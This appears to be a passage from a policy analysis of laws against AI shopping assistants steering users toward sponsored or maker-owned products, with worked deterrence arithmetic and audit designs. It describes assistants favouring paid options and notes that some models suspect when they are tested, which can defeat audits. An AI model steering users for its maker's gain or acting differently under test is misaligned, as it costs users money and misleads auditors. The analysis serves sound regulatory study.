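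Operators would also have to keep an internal register of every arrangement that influences answers, and let users ask whether any reply in the conversation was subject to such an arrangement. They could not instruct the assistant to deny it. The FTC and state attorneys general could sue. Injured users could also sue for their actual loss or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. For deliberate breaches, a court could award up to three times that amount. The $1,000 matters because few people would sue over a loss as small as buying a slightly worse pair of headphones.

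Representative Seth Magaziner argues for the bill on the grounds that traditional search labels its adverts, while a chatbot gives one blended reply. *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), from his office, cites a study of flight bookings in which "almost all" models favoured sponsored options. This is apparently the experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which most models favoured them.

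Salvi and colleagues found that labels barely changed what people chose when a model was promoting the sponsored book, so even a perfect notice might protect users very little. The register could do more because it would give investigators a list of arrangements to test.

The bill's other weakness is in how it handles the maker's own products. The bill defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange of money, data, preferential access or something else of value. If a maker trains its assistant to recommend the maker's own headphones, there is no obvious exchange, so no notice is required. Legal separation might close this gap, because a payment between separate assistant and headphone companies would look much more like an exchange.

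### Europe's Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling, with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would also add nearly twenty new obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions.

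The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act covers subjects ranging from subscriptions and personalised prices to AI agents acting on people's behalf, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. How well the rules would protect people who use agents is one of the questions that still need careful study, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

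The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, had put forward a more specific proposal before the Commission published its text. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek (2026) argues that adverts reverse a maker's incentives. Under a subscription, every prompt uses the maker's computing power, so the ideal customer gets a lot of value from little use. Under adverts, revenue grows with the time people spend, how much they confide and how easily they can be influenced.

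Goutbeek would restrict adverts on AI products that people use for emotional support or therapy. Providers would have to go without adverts unless they could show that their product neither responds to therapeutic concerns nor simulates empathy. OpenAI could hardly show that for ChatGPT, so the rule would come close to banning adverts in general-purpose assistants, though Goutbeek's concern is companionship rather than shopping.

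If that proves politically impossible, Goutbeek suggests banning paid influence inside AI-generated answers. The ban would allow labelled adverts underneath and would not cover a maker's own products. The argument for acting now is that no major provider embeds sponsored content in chatbot answers, so no company yet has revenue to defend. Google's adverts inside AI Overviews in some markets qualify that claim, but the reasoning about timing is still good. OpenAI promises to keep payment out of its answers, so a law holding it to that promise would cost it nothing today.

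Goutbeek also proposes a duty of care for assistants that people rely on emotionally, and an independent testing body modelled on Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested cars and published star ratings since 1997. Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but when the Rover 100 got one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer withdrew it. Goutbeek wants the new body to test for flattery and emotional manipulation, but similar tests could check whether assistants steer users toward products their makers sell or advertise.

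### What loyalty means in agency law

The American bill borrows its idea of loyalty from agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Riedl and Desai (2025) give an example of the duty in *AI Agents and the Law*. You give an agent a budget of $10,000 to buy 100 widgets. The agent buys them for $9,000, charges you $10,000 and keeps the difference. You paid what you meant to pay, but the agent broke the duty of loyalty because any benefit from the purchase belongs to you.

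In Riedl and Desai's software example, a user wants an item for under $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The agent meets the usual standards for training assistants, since it was helpful, stayed within the budget and told no lies, but a human agent who did this would be in breach of duty. Riedl and Desai extend the point to a model that picks the more expensive seller because that seller opposes animal cruelty, a value the model absorbed in training. The maker earns nothing from this choice, but the user still pays more for a preference that isn't their own.

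Traditional agency law is stricter than Warner's bill in one respect. It bars agents from profiting by their position, so taking the $5 from a shop that charges the same price would be a breach even though the user lost nothing. It is looser in another, because the person the agent works for can consent to the arrangement, which Warner's draft doesn't allow.

The law can't simply treat a chatbot as a human agent, because software doesn't agree to serve anyone and can't be sued. Riedl and Desai also note that OpenAI's published rules for its models in early 2025 ranked platform and developer instructions above the user's, the opposite of what loyalty requires when they conflict. Any duty therefore has to bind a company. Lange would assign it to whichever company has the relevant control. A maker would answer for training, a travel site would answer for the settings it controls, and they would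 share duties where they share control.

### Whether the conflict itself is the breach

Scholars who want such a duty disagree about what would breach it. In Lange's view, a conflict of interest breaches it whether or not any user ends up worse off. Retraining a model to stop flattering people would therefore improve its answers without ending the breach, because the same managers would make the next decision and would still have an interest in engagement.

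Fiduciary law requires a fiduciary to eliminate a conflict of interest if possible. Otherwise, the fiduciary must neutralise it so that it can't affect the decision, or stop the activity if that fails. Lange's measures for makers all fall under neutralising. They are separate teams, independent review of training, records of why the maker took each decision that affects users, and named people who answer for those decisions.

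Applied strictly to adverts, this order would be harder on OpenAI than Lange's own measures. Anthropic runs an assistant without adverts, so the conflict they create can evidently be eliminated, and the law then shouldn't accept a firewall as a second-best solution. OpenAI would answer that removing adverts would end the free service for many people. Lange doesn't go this far, and lets makers run profitable businesses as long as profit doesn't override users' interests.

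*Who Does Your AI Work For?* would require an assistant to remove a conflict of interest or, in many cases, just disclose it. If the conflict was serious enough, the assistant could decline to answer and explain why. An assistant has a conflict if a reasonable person would think its ownership, finances or political incentives compromise it, a definition that covers more than Magaziner's bill does. For example, Grok would remind a user who asked about Elon Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral about its owner. A shopping assistant would give a similar reminder before recommending its maker's headphones.

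Disclosure is cheaper and leaves users free to decide, but they have to work out for themselves how much to discount the assistant's advice. Lange's approach spares them that task but requires inspectors inside the company.

### The missing proposal

None of these proposals includes full separation. Neither American bill would require an assistant to have a different owner from an advertising business or a shop, or even to be in a separate legal entity. Lange proposes only separate teams inside one company. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial objectives but don't say who should own what, and Tannenbaum would split the adviser from the selling agent. The American bill closest to full separation is still the Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021, which predates ChatGPT.

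In 2019 Khan, the leading advocate of separating platforms from commerce, and the law professor David Pozen criticised an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries", bound to their users much as doctors are to patients. As Lange summarises their objections, the business model contains a structural conflict, the duty would be hard to enforce at scale, and the fiduciary label might crowd out stronger measures. Lange responds by limiting the duty to assistants that people rely on over time and offering it alongside competition law.

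### The case against these rules

Industry's main objection is that adverts pay for free access, which is how OpenAI defends them. Goutbeek replies that if AI therapy works, regulators should approve it as a medical device and health services should deliver it, and if it doesn't, nobody loses much when the free version disappears. That answers the objection only for therapy. Someone who uses free ChatGPT to compare headphones or write a job application gets a real benefit that they could lose.

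Most of these proposals leave labelled adverts alone. Magaziner's bill would hardly affect ChatGPT's current adverts, which OpenAI says don't influence the answers. Warner's rule on data is the exception, because adverts that can't draw on the conversation are worth less. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the rule to push providers towards subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by businesses, though sponsorship could bring back the conflict of interest.

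There is also a reasonable argument against applying platform rules to assistants. Those rules were written for platforms that people can't easily leave. Facebook's users stay because their friends are there, but anyone can ask two assistants the same question about headphones. Goutbeek concedes that these network effects are weaker for AI. If users can switch, an assistant that steers them may lose them. Rules written now could also fit assistants badly in a few years.

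This argument depends on users noticing the steering, and the experiments give little reason to expect that they will. People also become attached to an assistant. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, users protested so strongly that the company brought it back within days. An assistant with a long memory of its user is even harder to replace.

The access rules have drawbacks too. Goodman notes that the EU has struggled to enforce similar duties against Apple and Meta. Opening a shop to outside agents may give attackers more ways in, and Warner's bill doesn't settle who pays when an honest agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that ends in a far more expensive booking than the user expected. Under the draft, even a person who runs an agent only for personal use counts as a provider and would have to register with the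 FTC. Goodman also worries that the FTC could come under political pressure over which agents it admits, because in 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

Goodman's hardest objection is that a breach would be difficult to prove. Shoppers weigh price, quality, status and ethics in ways they may never spell out, so an agent has to guess. If it buys comfortable headphones for a user who has mentioned long train journeys but cares more about sound, the choice could be an honest mistake or the result of a payment, and Goodman warns that the two will be difficult to tell apart. Records of what the agent did would help, but models' explanations of why they did it aren't reliable. The objection is strongest against duties that require someone to judge the purchase. Rules on what the maker may earn, or what data its advertising staff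 may see, don't require anyone to decide which headphones were best.

Riedl and Desai think the industry could head off rigid regulation by training models to be loyal. They point to eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year on detecting counterfeits although no law required it to. This helped eBay win a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany. However, users can seldom tell when an assistant is steering them, whereas Tiffany could recognise a fake Tiffany necklace.

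## One purchase under six regimes: a worked comparison

Goodman's objection that a breach would be hard to prove matters most when a maker gains a lot from each steered sale. We can compare the rules on that point using an example with invented numbers.

Suppose a user asks an assistant which headphones to buy. Pair A is worth $20 more to the user than its price and would earn the assistant's maker nothing. Pair B is worth $14 more to the user than its price and would earn the maker $10. Steering the user from A to B therefore costs the user $6 and earns the maker $10.

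The $10 could be the maker's profit on its own headphones or a commission from another company. The table gives the maker's gain from one steered sale under each regime, where p is the chance that a regulator catches and punishes the maker and F is the penalty.

| Rule | The maker sells pair B | Another company sells pair B |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $10 |
| Disclosure | $10, minus sales lost when users heed the notice | The same |
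| Neutrality rule | $10 − pF | $10 − pF |
| Firewall | $10 for the company, nothing for the team behind the barrier | The same |
| Legal separation | $10 for the owner, nothing for the assistant company | $10 |
| Ownership separation | Cannot arise | $10 |
| Payment ban | $10 | Nothing, if the seller obeys |

### Disclosure

Under disclosure, the assistant tells the user that the maker earns $10 on pair B. Users who then ask about other headphones end up with pair A. Everyone else still loses $6. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about a tenth, and that reduction may have been due to chance. If a notice had the same effect here, the maker's average gain from steering would fall from $10 to about $9.

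Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, give disclosure a bigger role. In their model, two sellers pay commissions to an adviser, and customers who can see the commissions will pay less for a product the adviser has been paid to push. Raising a commission therefore lowers the price a seller can charge, so both sellers offer smaller commissions. But the customers in the model correctly work out how much each commission biases the advice, and the e-book buyers did not.

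### What it takes to deter steering

A neutrality rule doesn't rely on the user. The maker gains $10 from steering and loses F with probability p, so the rule deters it only if

pF > 10.

The maker gains $10 from each steered sale, so if regulators catch one in a hundred, the penalty for each one caught must exceed $1,000 to deter steering. Requiring the maker to refund the user's $6 loss would not deter it even if regulators caught every case, because the maker would still be $4 ahead. Magaziner's bill would let a user claim up to $1,000 for a missing notice. At 1% detection, a maker that paid the maximum in each case would break even on steering.

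A regulator can cover millions of sales in one case, but the law usually caps the total fine. The limit under the Digital Markets Act is 10% of a year's turnover for a first offence. If steering brought in 1% of turnover each year and went on for three years before the decision, the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of being fined were above 30%.

The condition also assumes that the assistant knows pair A is better. Usually it has to guess, and Inderst and Ottaviani's model covers that case. Let q be the probability that A suits the user better, let f<sub>A</sub> and f<sub>B</sub> be the commissions, and let w be the expected penalty for selling the unsuitable pair. The adviser recommends A only if

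q ≥ ½ − (f<sub>A</sub> − f<sub>B</sub>)/(2w).

With no commission on A and $10 on B, an expected penalty of $12 satisfies the simple condition, yet the adviser still recommends B unless it is about 92% sure that A is better. Lowering that threshold to 55% requires an expected penalty of $100, or $10,000 per unsuitable sale if 1% are detected. A penalty just large enough to stop blatant steering therefore fails to prevent it in most doubtful cases, which Goodman thinks will be the hardest to prove.

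Steering can also make users trust the maker less. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* cites research by Farmer and Harding, who found that clear signs of a profit motive can make people pay less for products an AI recommends. Suppose a user is worth $60 in future profit and one steered user in twenty notices and leaves. Steering then costs the maker another $3 on average, so if 1% of steering is detected, a penalty above $700 is enough to deter it. Without any penalty, more than one steered user in six would have to notice and leave to deter the maker.

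The fear of losing users' trust restrains a maker less when it is unsure of its future. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, an adviser that could lose its business over bad advice is less careful when future profits count for less, for example because it expects tougher competition. Competition between assistants makes it easier for a cheated user to leave, but it may also make a struggling maker keener to take the $10 now.

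The effect of a neutrality rule also depends on how it defines neutrality. It is hard to check whether an assistant judges every product by the same criteria, so a regulator might prefer a quota. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) analyses a rule that makes an adviser send half of its users to each of two sellers. The rule removes the bias but leaves consumers worse off, because sellers have less reason to improve their offers. If 80% of buyers relied on the assistant, a seller that improved its headphones would win only a fifth as many extra customers as without the quota.

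### Firewalls and separate companies

A firewall keeps both the answering model and the people who build it from learning that the company makes money on pair B. If the firewall holds, the user gets pair A. But the company still earns $10 on every pair B it sells, and its executives decide which version of the assistant to release. If a new version happens to move five buyers in a hundred from A to B, it costs users an average of 30 cents per request and earns the company 50 cents.

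Under legal separation, the headphone company earns the $10, while the assistant company earns nothing and bears the $3 loss of trust. Directors who looked only at the assistant company's accounts would refuse to steer. But the owner of both companies appoints those directors and comes out $7 ahead if they steer. Outside shareholders in the assistant company would help, because they would share the $3 loss but not the $10 gain, and so would have reason to complain.

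### Ownership separation and the payment ban

If the headphone business has a different owner, its profit no longer gives the maker a reason to steer buyers. But the seller of pair B can pay the same $10 as a commission, just as airlines paid travel agents they did not own, and the independent assistant company then faces the original choice. The seller may be able to pay less. If the assistant company's only cost from steering is $3 in lost trust, a $4 commission is enough, and the seller keeps the other $6.

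The seller of pair A could offer a commission too. Inderst and Ottaviani find that when two sellers are equally efficient, their commissions cancel out and the advice is unbiased. That result depends on the payments being simple. According to *When Liability is Not Enough* (2022), bonus-style payments bias recommendations even between identical sellers, because what an adviser earns on one recommendation then depends on the others. Airline overrides were payments of this kind. Separately owned businesses can also produce bias without paying each other. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how a shop adjusting its rankings and sellers adjusting their listings can each learn by trial and error that exploiting a shopping agent's habits is profitable.

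Economists disagree about how much ownership separation helps even when the seller can't pay. In de Cornière and Taylor's model, it helps only when sellers compete mainly on price, because a favoured seller with captive customers then charges more. When sellers compete mainly on quality, extra customers can give the favoured seller more reason to invest, and some bias may benefit consumers. Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, find that a ban on selling there can hurt consumers even if the platform would otherwise copy rivals' products and favour its own. In the cases they consider most realistic, policies that prevent the copying and favouring work better than a ban. That finding assumes the policies succeed, and a neutrality rule with a $500 penalty would fail at a 1% detection rate.

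A payment ban makes the commission illegal, so the seller of pair B does better to use some of its $10 to cut its price. A $7 cut leaves the user $21 better off with pair B, and a loyal assistant will then recommend it. Without the ban, the seller could win the same sale by paying the assistant company $4, and the user would be only $14 better off.

Inderst and Ottaviani warn that banning commissions can make advice less efficient, because a seller with lower costs can no longer outbid its rival for recommendations. But the adviser in their model considers only the commission and how well the product fits, not its price. An assistant that compares prices for its user would favor the cheaper seller without a commission, so this objection is weaker for assistants.

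The ban would also need enforcing, but each payment would appear in two companies' accounts. If inspectors found one illegal commission in four, a penalty of just over $40 for each one found would be enough to deter them.

A payment ban alone leaves the maker free to earn the full $10 by promoting its own headphones. It might also encourage mergers, because a brand that could no longer pay a maker could sell itself to one. Oxera (2015), a consultancy that studied bans on commission in finance, warned that it is hard to put independent brokers and companies' in-house distributors on an equal footing. Combining the ban with ownership separation removes both sources of the $10, though the maker would still have a reputation to protect.

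### Testing for neutrality

The best way to raise the chance of detection is an experiment in which an auditor asks the assistant the same shopping questions many times, changes only the sponsor, and counts how often the assistant recommends pair B. If the answers are neutral, that share will be about the same whether the sponsor is B's seller, A's seller or nobody. The auditor needs the version without a sponsor because an assistant might favor both sponsors' products over a third company's. The auditor doesn't have to decide which pair is better, so the test avoids much of Goodman's problem.

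The main cost is the number of questions. Suppose the assistant recommends pair B about half the time, and the auditor wants to detect a change of 5 percentage points. The number needed on each side is

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a yes-or-no result that comes up half the time, and the 2 is there because both sides vary. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

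Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 351 requests to each system they studied, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more, even if every answer were independent. Their searches produced a usable AI Overview 38% of the time, so collecting 1,570 overviews would take about 4,100 searches. Because answers to the same question resemble each other, an auditor should use many different questions and would need more answers than the formula gives.

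Small biases take many more answers to detect, about 39,000 on each side for a one-point difference. If an assistant handled 100 million such purchases a year, a one-point bias would steer a million sales, worth $10 million to the maker, and the 1,570-question test would almost certainly miss it.

Outsiders can't normally change the sponsor, but an auditor could buy adverts for a brand and switch the campaign on and off on random days to test whether paying for adverts affects answers. The auditor couldn't change who owns the maker's headphones, though. To test the effect of ownership, a regulator would have to make the company run a copy of the assistant in which its headphones carried an unfamiliar brand name. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) observes that outside audits are among the few ways to evaluate chatbots unless researchers get vetted access to their outputs.

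Sponsor-swap tests have some predictable blind spots:

- **Personalised answers.** Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a fresh, logged-out browser session each time they put a question to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites. A maker could steer only logged-in users whose tastes it knows well, and such a test would find nothing.
- **Long conversations.** Half of their questions were eight words or shorter. Li produced steering through a slanted follow-up question, and someone who asks once and leaves never sees one. A fuller audit would need simulated users who hold whole conversations.
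- **Slow changes in taste.** Qiu and Mei include the long-term shaping of preferences among the kinds of commercial influence. If months of conversation taught a user to value comfort, recommending the comfortable pair would look loyal.
- **Recognition.** Some models already suspect when they are being tested, and thousands of similar questions are easy to notice.

A passed test is therefore weak evidence of loyalty, whereas a clear failure is strong evidence of steering.

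### Where the line would run

Separation replaces the problem of detecting bias with the problem of deciding which parts of the business go on each side. Kramer and Feasey (2020) call structural separation a remedy of last resort, partly because of these boundary problems, which continue after the split. For an assistant, the line is hard to draw in at least four places.

**Training.** The model has to stay with the assistant company, because a supplier with a headphone business could otherwise build in a preference before handing it over. The advert and shopping businesses could still buy access to the model like any other customer. Sales data are harder to place, because training on which headphones people return can improve the advice, while training on which pair earned the most will make it worse. A sensible rule would allow training on returns and complaints but exclude commissions,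 profit margins and advert clicks.

**Search.** An assistant needs an index of the web, and Google's index also supports its search adverts. A separate assistant company would have to buy ordinary results on the same terms as its competitors. The rule would also have to cover how the assistant chooses among the results. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that OpenAI's API retrieved an average of 37 pages per question and cited about three. OpenAI and Google also have licensing deals for real-time access to Reddit. Reddit appeared in 35% of the AI Overviews that displayed sources, though nobody has shown that the deal is the reason. The law would have to allow such contracts without letting a headphone brand use one to buy a recommendation.

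**Checkout.** The law may not need to separate anything here. If the maker earns a flat $2 whichever headphones the user buys, instead of a percentage of the price, it gains nothing by steering the user from A to B. But it still gains $2 if it persuades someone with a good old pair to replace them.

**Data.** The assistant has to remember what the user wants, and adverts are worth more when the advert business knows it too. Separation would cost more money here than in the other three, and the amount depends partly on how much a separate advert company would want to know.

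### Splitting a marketplace from its adverts

*Separating Advertising and Marketplace Functions of E-commerce Platforms* (Zhang, Kwark and colleagues, 2025) models that question for an online marketplace. In the model, two sellers stand at opposite ends of a line, and shoppers are spread evenly between them according to taste. The marketplace takes a percentage of each sale and auctions two advert slots, one more prominent than the other. Whoever runs the adverts can choose, at no cost, how precisely to identify each shopper's taste.

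More precise targeting raises the marketplace's commission income and lowers advert income. When sellers can tell who prefers their product, they compete less on price, so prices rise. But a seller has little reason to bid for a shopper who clearly prefers the rival, so bids fall. A company that earns both kinds of income may want precise targeting if its commission rate is high enough. A separate advert company earns only advert income, so it chooses no targeting.

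The split therefore makes products cheaper. Suppose a pair of headphones is worth $100 to its ideal buyer and up to $60 less to other shoppers, and the two ad slots have click rates of 70% and 50%. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the price is about $66 with perfect targeting and about $53 with none. Shoppers see less suitable adverts, but as a group they never lose from the split and often gain. Sellers never gain, and they lose when targeting gets worse. According to the paper's abstract, consumers lose and sellers gain, but its main proposition and proofs give the result described here.

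Total welfare can fall, because more people buy the product that suits them less. But Zhang and colleagues prove a loss only under a restrictive condition, which requires, among other things, that more than about 90% of shoppers click even the less prominent advert. At lower click rates, their numerical examples include cases where total welfare rises.

The model gives some support for separating adverts from shopping, but it doesn't transfer easily to assistants. Its shoppers see two adverts and get no advice, whereas a user who gets a single recommendation would suffer more from a bad match. Its click rates are also fixed, however relevant the advert. Real users are more likely to click on adverts that interest them, which gives a separate advert company a reason for targeting that the model leaves out. In the model, a company that takes no commission on purchases would not target adverts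 at all, but OpenAI currently takes no commission and still matches adverts to conversations.

### Who would pay for free users

By August 2026, ChatGPT's adverts were bringing in $1 billion a year, or less than $1 for each of its more than a billion users. If the law forbade adverts altogether, OpenAI could replace that revenue with about four million more subscribers at $20 a month. The revenue to replace will be much larger if adverts grow as OpenAI plans.

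A ban on paid recommendations would let labelled adverts continue, but it could leave some users without an adviser. Using a model where advisers choose whether to enter the market, Thiel argues that if consumers will pay less for advice than sellers paid in commission, advisers may leave and consumers may end up worse off. Suppose the user in the example would choose badly alone and be only $12 better off. A loyal assistant is then worth up to $8 to the user, while steering is worth $10 to the maker. If the assistant costs $9 per purchase to provide, commission would cover that cost but fees would not, so the user gets $12 after the ban instead of $14. If it costs $1 and charges $2, the user keeps $18.

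The cheaper case is probably more realistic for an assistant that already has a billion users, because one more answer costs little. It is less certain for a new company that still has to recover the cost of training its model. Some people would also refuse to pay $2 for something worth $8 to them. Oxera warned that upfront fees can deter people from seeking financial advice, and a fee for advice on headphones may also deter users who have always had a free assistant.
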